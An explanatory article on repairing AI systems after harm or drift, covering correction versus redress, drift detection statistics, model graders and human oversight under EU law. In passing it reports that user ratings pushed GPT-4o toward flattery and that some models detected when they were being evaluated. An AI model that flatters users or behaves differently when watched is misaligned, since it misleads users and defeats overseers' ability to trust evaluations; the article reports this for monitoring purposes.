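# Repairing AI systems after harm or drift: feedback, correction, oversight and redress

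## What is being repaired when an AI system goes wrong?

Organisations use AI systems to rank job applicants, transcribe doctors' notes, flag suspected fraud and carry out whole tasks in other software. Some of these systems harm people or drift from the standard they met when approved. Repair is everything people do afterwards to put things right, including finding the fault, changing or withdrawing the model, reorganising the work around it, reversing decisions, paying compensation and apologising. Engineers, regulators, lawyers, sociologists and philosophers each study part of this work, often under different names.

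An AI system that goes wrong may need repairs beyond the model, though public discussion tends to treat the model as the thing that broke. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, illustrate this with an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Its fairness depends partly on its statistics, and somebody has to choose among conflicting fairness measures. An agency could satisfy its chosen measure and still treat people unfairly, because fairness also depends on whether civil servants have room to depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can object, bring new evidence and appeal to someone independent.

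### The system and the people in it

Such an arrangement is a sociotechnical system, which depends on people, organisations and rules as well as technology to work. Kudina and van de Poel begin with technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning written or customary social rules. For AI they add artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings without a person adjusting them, and the technical rules that govern how those agents interact. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) recounts Trist's 1981 argument that good performance needs the "joint optimization" of the technical and social parts. Adjusting only one part may therefore not improve the whole.

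"Assemblage" refers more specifically to the changing combination of people, models, data, rules and organisations that produced a given outcome. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala come close to this in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* when they describe algorithmic systems as "dynamic arrangements of people and code". An assemblage can span several companies, and the people and organisations in it may not know of one another.

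In an invented case, a benefits office pays housing support to 10,000 households. It buys a fraud score from a software firm, and whenever a household scores above a threshold, payment stops until a caseworker has reviewed the file. In the first months, caseworkers clear many of the flagged households. Then caseloads grow, managers start counting closed files, and clearing a flag takes a page of written reasons while confirming one takes a single click. After two years, caseworkers have stopped questioning the score. Households can appeal, but an appeal takes a year.

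Under the definitions in *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, the software firm is the provider, which develops and supplies the AI system, and the office is the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A body that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, so the office would hold both roles if it had commissioned its own scoring system. On paper, the caseworkers still provide human oversight, because the office has assigned them to monitor the system and they have the power to intervene.

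Correction is a change to the model, the software or its rules of use that aims to stop a fault. Redress is what the people harmed receive, such as a reversed decision, a restored loss, money or an apology. The law can require one without the other. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, a provider whose high-risk system breaches the Act must bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. (Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching the market; a recall takes it back from deployers who already have it, or disables it.) These duties all concern the system. The Act covers remedies for people separately, so a provider could meet all its duties under Article 20 while the households in the invented case went unpaid. People affected by a fault also seem to see correction and redress as different. In *From Rights to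 Rites* (2026), a study of smart homes, participants consistently distinguished fixing a functional fault from acknowledging what it had meant to them and re-establishing respect.

### Harm and wrong

*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) points out that most writing on algorithmic harm never defines harm. The paper adopts the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which a harm is a setback to an interest, something a person has a stake in, that leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. A wrong is unjust treatment, a breach of what one party owes another.

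Harming someone and wronging them often coincide, but either can happen without the other. A company that uses an automated system to choose layoffs, and has good grounds for the choice, harms the employee without wronging her. So does a hospital whose software sets the right dose of radiation for a cancer patient. An employer whose hiring algorithm rejects a qualified applicant because of a legally protected characteristic wrongs her, even if she happily takes a better job elsewhere and has lost nothing she wanted.

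Feinberg's definition has known weaknesses, some of which Diberardino and colleagues concede. Because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, it handles overlapping causes badly. If the score stops a household's payment on Monday, and a clerical error would have stopped it on Tuesday anyway, then on a strict reading the score did almost no harm, which few people would accept. The distinction between harm and wrong still holds, and repair depends on it because a wrong generally creates stronger duties than a harm does. The fact that someone was harmed does not by itself oblige anyone else to remedy it. Diberardino and colleagues add that harms without wrongs can still need remedies, and that leaving a harm unaddressed can lead to a new wrong.

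Any screening tool a benefits office uses will flag some honest people. If a caseworker reads the file and restores the payment in two days, the household has suffered a small harm and arguably no wrong. If nobody reads the file and the appeal takes a year, the office has wronged the household. The model's score is the same in both cases, so inspecting the model could not show which one occurred.

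A harder example is a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to assign extra care. It used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were, and so selected white patients over Black patients who were just as sick. Diberardino and colleagues hold that the white patients were also wronged, as participants in an unjust system, even though they benefited from it. This stretches the meaning of "wronged", and it is hard to see what redress would mean for them. But the view does suggest why paying the patients who lost out may not be enough. Philosophers use the term "moral repair" for the further work of restoring trust, hope and standing between wrongdoers, the people they wronged and their community.

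### Three sources of drift

A system can be sound when it is approved and cause harm later. A deployed system drifts when its behaviour or effects depart, gradually or suddenly, from the norm against which it was approved. Drift has three sources, and each needs a different response.

**The world or the users change.** Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala observe that things can break down "even as their own state remains stable", because their circumstances have changed. Suppose the firm built the fraud score when most claimants drew steady wages. Many now do delivery work, so their income varies from week to week, and the unchanged code counts that variation as a sign of concealment. The caseworkers' slide from checking to confirming also belongs in this category.

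An update to one AI system can cause failures in another that relies on its output. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from healthcare. One company's software transcribes doctors' speech into electronic health records, and another company's model uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The speech company releases an update that improves overall accuracy but garbles a few medical terms for doctors with certain accents. In some hospitals, the sepsis estimates become inaccurate and doctors respond late to patients in danger. The hospitals then drop the sepsis product, although its maker changed nothing and may not know that the speech company exists.

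**The norm changes while the system stays the same.** A court might rule that the office must hear a household before stopping its payment, or public tolerance might shift without any ruling. The system would still meet the norm under which it was approved, but not the current one. Kudina and van de Poel argue that values guide people through moral problems but also arise from their dealings with technology, which can unsettle old values and suggest new ones.

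Rollback, or returning to the earlier version, is an obvious remedy for a bad update but does not help when the labour market has changed. Retraining on recent data may help in that case. When a norm has changed, neither remedy works until people have decided what the system should now do, or whether it should run at all. Legal definitions do not always reflect these differences. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to the AI system itself, so a change in the population alone does not count.

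### The repair cycle

Repair runs in a rough order: notice, diagnose, correct, redress, verify.

Hopkins and colleagues treat recognition of a harm as a precondition of any redress, although the party that recognises it need not be the one responsible. In the benefits office case, the households know about the harm within days, but the office learns of it a year later, through the appeals queue.

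Diagnosing a failure means finding what caused the harm, and there may be no neutral way to do that. In the hospital case, the speech company can blame the way others integrated its product, and the sepsis company can blame its suppliers. People may even disagree about whether there is a fault. The sociologist Christopher Henke followed maintenance workers around a university campus and repeatedly encountered what he calls the cold-office problem, which Colgate University describes in an article on his work. An office worker, often a woman, reports that her heating is broken. A mechanic, often a man, finds the controls working perfectly. If he tests only the thermostat, he will close the job, but she will still be cold, partly because architects have historically designed offices around men's comfort.

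Correction and redress come next and can happen at the same time. An office can restore a household's payment before anyone knows why the score went wrong, and it can switch off the score before investigating. Verification then has to establish whether the fault is gone, whether the change has caused a new one, and whether the people harmed have received what the office owed them. What people learn from verification helps them notice later problems.

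Hopkins and colleagues divide the responses to harm differently. Their typology has four members, which the hospital case illustrates:

| Response | What it does | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Halts the harm | The hospital stops using the sepsis model, or the speech company reverts to its older version |
| Repair | Corrects the harm, aiming to return the harmed party to its earlier state | The speech company fixes the transcription of the garbled terms |
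| Reparation | Compensates | Patients win damages; hospitals get a discount on their licences |
| Prevention | Acts before a harm occurs | The companies disclose and test updates before release |

Here, "repair" covers halting, correcting and compensating, as well as changes to the human work around the model. It includes prevention where people apply the lessons of one failure to the next. Hopkins and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for one of four responses. "Recourse" in machine-learning research usually means the steps a person can take to reverse a decision about them, such as paying off a debt to qualify for a loan.

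The most useful part of their analysis may be the two conditions they set on any response. The response must be technically and legally achievable, and the necessary parties must agree to it or be compelled. Market structure affects both conditions. A single firm that owns the whole chain can trace and fix a fault by itself, but it has little reason to admit fault or pay, and hospitals cannot refuse one component of the bundle. If one firm supplies all the models but the health-record company is independent, the health-record company is well placed to spot a harmful update and press for a fix. If there are many small suppliers, a hospital can easily switch to another sepsis model, but the new model may draw on the same garbled transcripts. These arguments come from a stylised case, and the paper does not test them on real supply chains, but they show that an available fix may not be made.

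### Restoring an order or changing it

Returning people to their earlier state makes sense only if that state was acceptable. In *Repairing Infrastructures*, a book on how people fix bridges, buildings and networks, Henke and Sims (2020) distinguish repair as maintenance from repair as transformation. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala explain that maintenance keeps things running or brings them back to normal, and so protects the existing social and material order, while transformation deliberately rearranges it.

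One of the book's cases is the San Diego–Coronado Bridge, which planners in the 1960s ran through a Mexican-American neighbourhood. Artists later painted murals on its columns, and the site became a national landmark. In 1995 state engineers proposed wrapping the columns in steel to protect them from earthquakes. This was sensible bridge maintenance, but it would have covered the murals, and the engineers eventually negotiated a design that spared most of them.

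Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala warn that transformation can serve the powerful as easily as anyone else, so it is not automatically the better choice. The benefits office could transform itself by hearing every household before it stops a payment, or by dismissing its caseworkers on the ground that they never clear a flag anyway. Another option, which Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala take from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is to decline to repair the system. Fixing something means accepting, at least implicitly, that it deserves its place, and a breakdown gives people a rare chance to ask whether it does.

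### What a new model would mend

Suppose the office chooses the most familiar remedy and buys a better score. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 2% of the 10,000 households are cheating, and that the old score flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest households. That is 160 cheating households and 490 honest ones. The new score flags just as many cheating households but half as many honest ones, which leaves 245 honest households under suspicion.

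The new model would mend:

- the misreading of irregular income, provided the firm trains it on recent claims;
- half of the false flags from now on.

It would leave broken:

- the review, since the remaining 245 households would meet caseworkers who confirm whatever the score indicates;
- the targets and the form that taught the caseworkers to do so;
- the appeals queue, still a year long;
- the position of the 490 households already flagged, with their rent arrears, their debts and a suspicion of fraud on file;
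- the office's hearing, because news of the next fault would also arrive a year late;
- the rule that payment stops first and questions come afterwards.

People might even scrutinize a score with a better reputation less than they did the old one. Fixing several of the remaining faults would cost less than fixing the model did. The office could start with the form, by asking for as many reasons to confirm a flag as to clear one.

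## How does an operator notice that a system has drifted or is doing harm?

The benefits office in the invented case learned of the fault a year late, from the appeals queue. Like any operator, it could also have checked the data going into the system, the scores or answers coming out, what later happened to the people concerned, how often staff overrode the system, and what users reported. Operators also learn of incidents from outside, through regulators and public databases.

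None of these signals is both quick and conclusive. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that an operator who tracks only inputs and outputs may miss drift that matters to patients, and that tracking outcomes requires knowing the right answer, which is often unknown.

### What the signals can reveal

A system's inputs are the quickest thing to check, and the simplest fault is that they stop arriving. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly count showed that two of them had dropped to zero runs. In one case, the hospital's label for a type of MRI scan had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised the images. In the other, a change to the technical architecture had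 stopped images from reaching the algorithm, and the team retired it because a similar one was already running elsewhere. Both models still worked, but a team that measured only their accuracy would have had no new results to assess.

Missing input data can also be an early warning. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI tools in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, with no changes to the models or their thresholds. The tools' risk estimates became less reliable as more input fields were missing at prediction time. Changes in patient demographics had a much weaker and less consistent association with the decline. The study has a single author, and the systems are anonymised. It reports only associations, so it cannot establish that the missing fields caused the decline.

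Overrides may be a poor guide to a system's reliability, even though the staff who make them know the cases. In the two tools that logged overrides, Kopanitsa found only a weak link between how staff responded to alerts and how reliable the estimates were. One problem is that the override rate can change while the tool stays the same. *From model failure to system harm* reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat.

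The override rate can also fall. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Readers accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement held steady at one trust and rose at the other. Neither vendor updated its software during the study, and the X-rays came at random from one pool, so the rise probably came from a change in the readers. The researchers suspect growing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In the benefits office, a falling override rate would likewise have looked like improvement, even if staff were only deferring more to the system.

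User feedback can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, but the people who give it don't represent all users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' views for NIST, the American standards agency. Workshop attendees expected most users to ignore automatic surveys and unhappy users to answer them. People also stay silent when reporting is a burden or when they don't know they can do it, so a low number of complaints is hard to interpret. Positive feedback can also mislead. In 2025, users' thumbs-up ratings helped push OpenAI's GPT-4o model towards flattery.

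### Testing a change in the flagging rate

Suppose a lender uses a tool that flags risky loan applications, and its staff refuse the flagged ones. When the lender approved the tool, it flagged 8% of applications. Last month it flagged 11% of 2,000 applications, or 220 instead of the expected 160.

The number of applicants flagged by an unchanged tool would still vary around 160 from month to month, because the applicants differ. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance variation. For a proportion *p* among *n* independent cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. The rate has risen by 3 points, about 4.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise that large only a few times in a million, and analysts often start investigating at two or three standard errors.

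This treats the original 8% as exact. If the lender had estimated it from 2,000 earlier applications, both figures would be uncertain, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points. The change would then be 3.2 standard errors, which is still strong evidence.

The test shows that the flagging rate has changed, but not whether the change is wrong. A large local employer may have closed, so more applicants really cannot repay and the tool should flag more of them. Or a payroll company may have changed its file format, so the tool now reads some incomes as zero. Either would produce the same 220 flags, and the lender can only tell them apart by opening the files. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends the same approach for medical tools, investigating a shift first, with retraining as one possible response.

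An operator who runs such a test every week, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With enough data, almost any change will also be statistically significant. Among 200,000 applications, a move from 8% to 8.2% amounts to 3.3 standard errors, though it may not matter in practice. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand how large a change is worth acting on.

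### Control charts

A monthly test can miss a slow drift. If the lender's rate settles at 9%, each month's rate is only about 1.6 standard errors above normal, too little to look alarming.

Factories have long handled this problem with control charts, which plot a measure over time against limits for its normal variation. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes how the same method can be used on AI to separate ordinary fluctuation from "special-cause" variation, which has a specific source that someone can look for. The basic chart checks each point against the limits separately, while a cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of the deviations, so that small ones in the same direction add up.

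Each month the lender would take the deviation in standard errors, subtract an allowance of, say, 0.5 for noise, and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it turned negative. At a steady 9%, the total would grow by about 1.1 a month. With an alarm limit of 5, the chart would signal in the fifth month. A lower limit would detect the drift sooner but raise more false alarms.

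Luis and colleagues used a more refined version that works case by case. A statistical model first estimated, from the patient's age and sex, how likely the AI was to report a given finding. Each result then raised the total if it fitted doubled odds of a positive report better than unchanged odds, and lowered it if it fitted worse. A second chart looked for halved odds. With the lender's figures, a chart looking for doubled odds would add 0.62 for every flagged application and subtract 0.08 for every other one. At the approved rate of 8%, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total keeps falling back to zero. If the odds of a flag doubled, the rate would rise to about 15% and the total would climb.

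To set the alarm limit, the team simulated 5,000 runs of a stable tool and chose a level that about 5% of them would cross. The real charts produced few alarms. Staff of the company that makes the monitoring platform co-wrote this feasibility study, which offers little evidence on how many genuine failures the charts would catch. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team extracted one trust's data too late, so the results for inputs and outputs cover only the other trust.

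### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Outcomes seem to settle the question that the flagging rate leaves open, but they take time. With Kopanitsa's four tools, staff usually knew within 1 to 3 days whether a patient had gone to intensive care. Sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days, and confirmed outpatient diagnoses took 2 to 8 weeks. A loan can take years to go bad, and by then a faulty tool will have assessed thousands more applicants.

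A system can also change the outcomes used to judge it. If a warning prompts doctors to treat a patient early and she recovers, the record shows a predicted deterioration that never happened, so the successful warning looks like a false alarm.

An operator never sees some outcomes. The lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If all 60 of the extra applicants refused last month would have repaid in full, the lender's default figures would not show it. The benefits office has the reverse gap, since its caseworkers review only flagged households and never find the cheating households that the score did not flag.

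The usual remedy is to check a random sample of cases, regardless of the system's output. The lender could grant a small random share of the loans its tool would refuse, and accept some losses in exchange for the information. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a hospital where no radiologist reads the X-rays that an AI classes as normal. The hospital would lose its usual audits, which compare different readers' reports, and the article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the "normal" images. The samples have to be fairly large, because finding no mistakes in 300 images gives reasonable confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%.

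### Averages that hide harm

An operator with complete and timely data on outcomes can still miss harm if it looks only at the average. For example, a tool might make errors in 5% of cases. If an update lowers that rate to 4.5% for most people but triples it to 15% for a group that makes up a twentieth of the population, the overall rate stays at about 5%.

Separate figures for each group would expose this, though they are noisy for small groups. Among 2,000 cases the group has 100 members, and a rise from 5% to 15% would stand out at more than four standard errors. The operator would need several months of data to be sure of a rise to 8%. Checking dozens of groups also produces more false alarms. And the operator has to know which groups to check, which is difficult when the group is something like doctors with certain accents, as it was with the garbled medical transcripts.

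A single accuracy score can also mislead. Medical studies often report the AUROC, the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. It measures only ranking, so a tool can score well and still overestimate everyone's risk. Staff who act when the risk passes a threshold will then act too often. In the first six months, the AUROC of Kopanitsa's inpatient tool fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The calibration slope compares predicted risks with actual frequencies and is ideally 1. It later reached 0.71, by which point the tool's high estimates were much too high relative to its low ones.

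*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found that an emergency department model's AUROC averaged 0.875 over six simulated years, slightly better than in training. But the average daily error in its forecast of the beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A manager using the forecast to plan beds would have noticed the problem long before anyone monitoring the AUROC.

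### A national risk score that drifted

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used sepsis model began to generate many more alerts, which drew attention to drift in clinical tools. A much larger study has since measured drift in a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates every week for more than 5 million veterans in primary care. The score ranks veterans by how likely they are to be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores of 7.2 million veterans for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with hospital admissions and deaths by the following March.

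Among veterans whom the score placed in the top tenth for risk, 18.3% were hospitalized or died in the first of these periods and 14.3% in the last. The team estimated that this drop meant 18,288 more false positives. Some of the drop would be expected even if the model had no fault, because the share of all veterans who had either outcome also fell, from 3.8% to 3.0%. When fewer people have an outcome, a top tenth of fixed size will tend to contain more people who do not.

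Because the score is a ranking, it puts about a tenth of veterans in the top tenth every year, however badly it performs, so the lender's test would have found nothing. Input checks would have raised an alarm, since 19 of the score's variables had shifted markedly, including telehealth use and hospital admissions. That alarm would have been justified, but it would have left the cause unknown, because the drift did not shrink when the team rebuilt the model without the suspect variables.

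The study used old records, so we have to infer the delay to detection from its dates. The Veterans Health Administration put this version of the score into service in January 2019. Its performance had already fallen in the first winter after launch, from December 2019 to March 2020. Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in January 2023 and published it in August 2025. Staff may have noticed something earlier, but nearly three years passed between the first measurable drop and the start of this analysis. The paper links the drift chiefly to the pandemic, but its yearly figures suggest that the pandemic doesn't fully explain it, because the largest drop came in that first winter, most of which preceded the American lockdowns.

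It is unclear how common such drift is. People sometimes cite a finding by Vela and colleagues that 91% of models degrade over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this figure comes from 128 combinations of models and datasets across several fields, and is not an estimate of how many deployed tools will get worse.

### Monitoring language models

Most of these methods assume that someone can eventually mark a prediction right or wrong. A language model that drafts letters to claimants can write many acceptable letters and many bad ones, and it may answer the same request differently each time, as Rao and colleagues note. A person or a machine has to judge the answers before an operator can count errors.

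People who review a sample of a system's answers can take context into account and may recognise a kind of fault that nobody had listed, but they are slow and expensive, and they often miss rare harms. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, reviewers who read 500 answers a week have about a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous ones in a given week.

Many operators use a second language model as a grader. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes a monitor in which a model scores how far users' requests stray from the system's intended context. The software then compares a rolling average of the scores with a threshold the operator chooses. Its developers tested the monitor on synthetic data, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform with real users.

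The evidence on how reliable model graders are is thin and partly discouraging. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models grade more than 6,000 programs written by students over four years. The models agreed closely with one another but only moderately with the teachers. These results come from a classroom, teachers make mistakes too, and newer models may do better than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the study weakens the case for the common safeguard of having several models grade each answer and combining their verdicts, because if the models make the same mistakes, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

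Even a good grader can obscure a change in the share of bad answers. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, on good and bad answers alike. If 2% of answers are bad, it will fail 11.6% of all answers, and most of those will be good. If the share of bad answers doubles to 4%, the failure rate rises only to 13.2%. An operator who knows the grader's error rates can calculate the true share by subtracting the 10% error rate on good answers from the overall failure rate, then dividing by 0.8. But people have to measure those error rates by grading a sample of the same answers, and do so again whenever the grader changes, because otherwise an update to the grader will look like drift in the system.

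Operators can also run a fixed set of tests on every new version. *GRAFITE* (2026) describes a platform that groups reported problems into issues, attaches tests to each issue and reruns them on each release, with several models grading and people checking the results. This makes it easy to see whether an old fault has returned. Its developers acknowledge that biases and wrong evaluations are still likely. A fixed set also covers only faults that someone has already reported or imagined. Rao and colleagues mention models that detected when they were being evaluated, so such models may behave differently in real use.

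### The Social Responsibility Stack

Monitoring achieves little if nobody knows what to do when an alarm sounds, a complaint that Rao and colleagues heard at their workshops. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, December 2025) proposes linking monitoring to response using control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. A controller measures the state of a system, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. In Basir's proposal, the system includes the people and institutions around the model.

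The stack has six layers. The first turns values such as fairness into measurable limits, and the second maps who might be harmed and how. The third builds safeguards into the model and its interface, the fourth tracks how far users rely on it, and the fifth audits the running system. The sixth, at the top, is a governance board that sets the thresholds and decides on serious steps such as a rollback, with a council to represent the people affected.

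The audit layer follows four signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness drift | How far predictions for each group have moved from their baseline | At most 0.05 |
| Autonomy preservation | The share of decisions that had meaningful human review or could be contested | At least 0.80 |
| Cognitive burden | The load on users, from task-switching, reading explanations and a workload survey | No higher than the baseline |
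| Explanation clarity | How well users understand the explanations | At least 4 out of 5 |

When a signal crosses its limit, the operator is supposed to choose the smallest intervention that would bring the system back within bounds, such as sending more cases to human reviewers.

Basir reports no test of the stack and no data from any deployment. The paper illustrates the stack with hospital triage, self-driving vehicles and benefit eligibility, and leaves working implementations and field evaluations to future research. Basir also states that there is no formal guarantee that the system will stay within its limits.

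Some of the difficulties are clear without a trial. The fairness signal measures change from a baseline, so a model that was unfair from the start and stayed that way would get a perfect score of zero. A separate limit on the gap between groups' error rates could catch this, if the operator sets one. Like the lender's test, the signal would detect a change without showing whether it was for the worse. The autonomy signal depends on what the operator counts as meaningful review. If the benefits office counted every click on "confirm" as a review, it would score the maximum of 1 even if the caseworkers had stopped reading the files.

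## Can a person overseeing an AI catch its mistakes?

Overseers catch many of an AI system's mistakes, but they miss some and occasionally adopt an error they would have avoided working alone. Experiments with doctors, recruiters and bankers have produced all three results. How well overseers do depends largely on how an organisation sets up their job, including whether the process pauses for their review.

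### Approving a decision and watching over one

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for almost any human involvement in an AI system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no decision, her role is constitutive, meaning that her contribution is a necessary part of the process. Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for this role. If the decision goes ahead anyway, her role is corrective, meaning that she can stop or change the outcome but the process runs without her. This role is usually called "human on the loop".

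Approving a computer's actions and being able to veto them can look like almost identical roles. An influential scale of automation, published in 2000, places a computer that acts once a person approves one level below a computer that gives a person a limited time to object. But if the person doesn't respond, only the second computer acts.

The caseworkers in the invented benefits office hold both roles. The score automatically stops a household's payment, and a caseworker can only correct that later. But the file cannot close until she confirms or clears the flag, so no final decision is made without her. Managers could truthfully claim that a person decides every case, even though no one decided to stop the payment.

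Corrective oversight also varies in timing. Someone who watches a system live can intervene before an output takes effect, while someone who reads the logs once a week can only change how the system behaves in future. A person can also set limits in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency brake, which works too fast for the driver to correct, although she may be able to adjust its sensitivity. They suggest, but do not test, that advance limits may remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow.

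The same person can be both a gate and an overseer, which Baum and Laux treat as a problem for designers to reduce. Taking part in a process keeps people engaged and familiar with it, but makes it harder for them to judge from a distance. One remedy is to have someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions. Another is to show frontline workers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

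### What European law requires

Baum and Laux argue that two European laws dealing with human involvement require different things. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under that wording, the test is whether a person took part, so a caseworker who clicks "confirm" without reading the file has arguably met it.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If the same reasoning applied to a fraud score, a caseworker's later approval might not exempt the office from the rules on automated decisions.

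Article 14 of the AI Act, which will start to apply in December 2027, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, summarises it, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
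- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility.

Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring oversight that works in practice. They define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. On this reading, a caseworker who examines flagged files properly and intervenes when necessary may protect households better than one who must approve every file but reads none.

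Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that an inspector can see whether an office appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would overrule a wrong output. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines do at least rule out the most obvious evasion, in which a provider tries to take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot overturn its output.

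### A framework for designing oversight

Legal duties don't specify what an organisation should set up. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar. Baum and Laux are among its authors, so the two papers are not independent.

The framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the job of supervising the task layer, the people who do that job, their tools and their own organisational setting.

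Gaube and colleagues illustrate the layers with a hospital that uses AI to look for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. In the task layer, the tool highlights suspicious regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. Radiologists or emergency doctors then interpret the scan and decide on treatment, following the hospital's protocols. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool for drift. Software records the diagnoses and flags possible errors. The hospital has to give these overseers time for the work and a way to communicate with the frontline doctors.

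Oversight can take place at several levels, and Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three:

| Kind of oversight | Who might do it | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | One patient's scan and the tool's output | Correct the report before anyone acts on it |
| Systemic | A clinical safety officer or the tool's designer | Results from many scans over days or weeks | Retrain the tool, or limit which patients it covers |
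| Compliance | The hospital's compliance officer | Patients' reports, and legal and contractual duties | Order the retraining of the tool |

One person can oversee an AI at more than one level. A frontline radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm can correct each report and also tell the safety officer about the pattern.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they set three increasingly demanding standards. Handover means a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as when the brain-scan tool crashes and the radiologist works unaided. Error detection means she notices when a working tool has missed a bleed, and overrules it. Synergy means she also trusts the tool when it is right, and the two together do better than either would alone. An overseer who overrides correct outputs adds errors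 of her own, so spotting the tool's mistakes is not enough for synergy.

Even handover is difficult. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation often leaves people with the more demanding parts of a job while giving them less practice at it.

To detect an error, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the ability and authority to act, and a feasible way to do so. The benefits office could fail at any of these points. The file may not show why a household's income varies. If it does, a hurried caseworker may never open it, or may read the variation as concealment. If she realises the household is honest, she still has to write a page of reasons to clear it.

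Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they noticed that an organisation had two formal overseers, each of whom might leave the job to the other. It is useful to discover this before anyone is harmed, but the exercise did not measure whether the template reduces harm.

### Experiments with doctors

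*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors when they follow the machine's wrong advice.

Bauer cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues that measured how often wrong AI advice misleads doctors. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI tool's diagnosis and once without. The researchers randomised which round came first and left 14 days between rounds. They took the correct diagnoses from surgery or, for patients who had no surgery, from a panel of three specialists.

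With the tool, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 assisted readings, correct advice helped them fix 833 diagnoses they had got wrong on their own. They also changed 132 diagnoses from right to wrong when given wrong advice, and these made up 45.5% of the remaining errors.

The researchers' breakdown of the readings also gives a rough estimate of how many of the tool's mistakes the clinicians caught. The tool was wrong in about 9% of readings. Clinicians who could see its advice still gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of those, down from about 77% when they had worked without it. So they caught most of the tool's mistakes, but its advice made them less accurate on the scans it got wrong.

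Bauer attributes all 132 of these errors to automation bias, which is probably too many, because some clinicians would have changed their answers between rounds anyway. In about 64 readings, a clinician who had been wrong alone gave the right diagnosis despite the tool's wrong advice.

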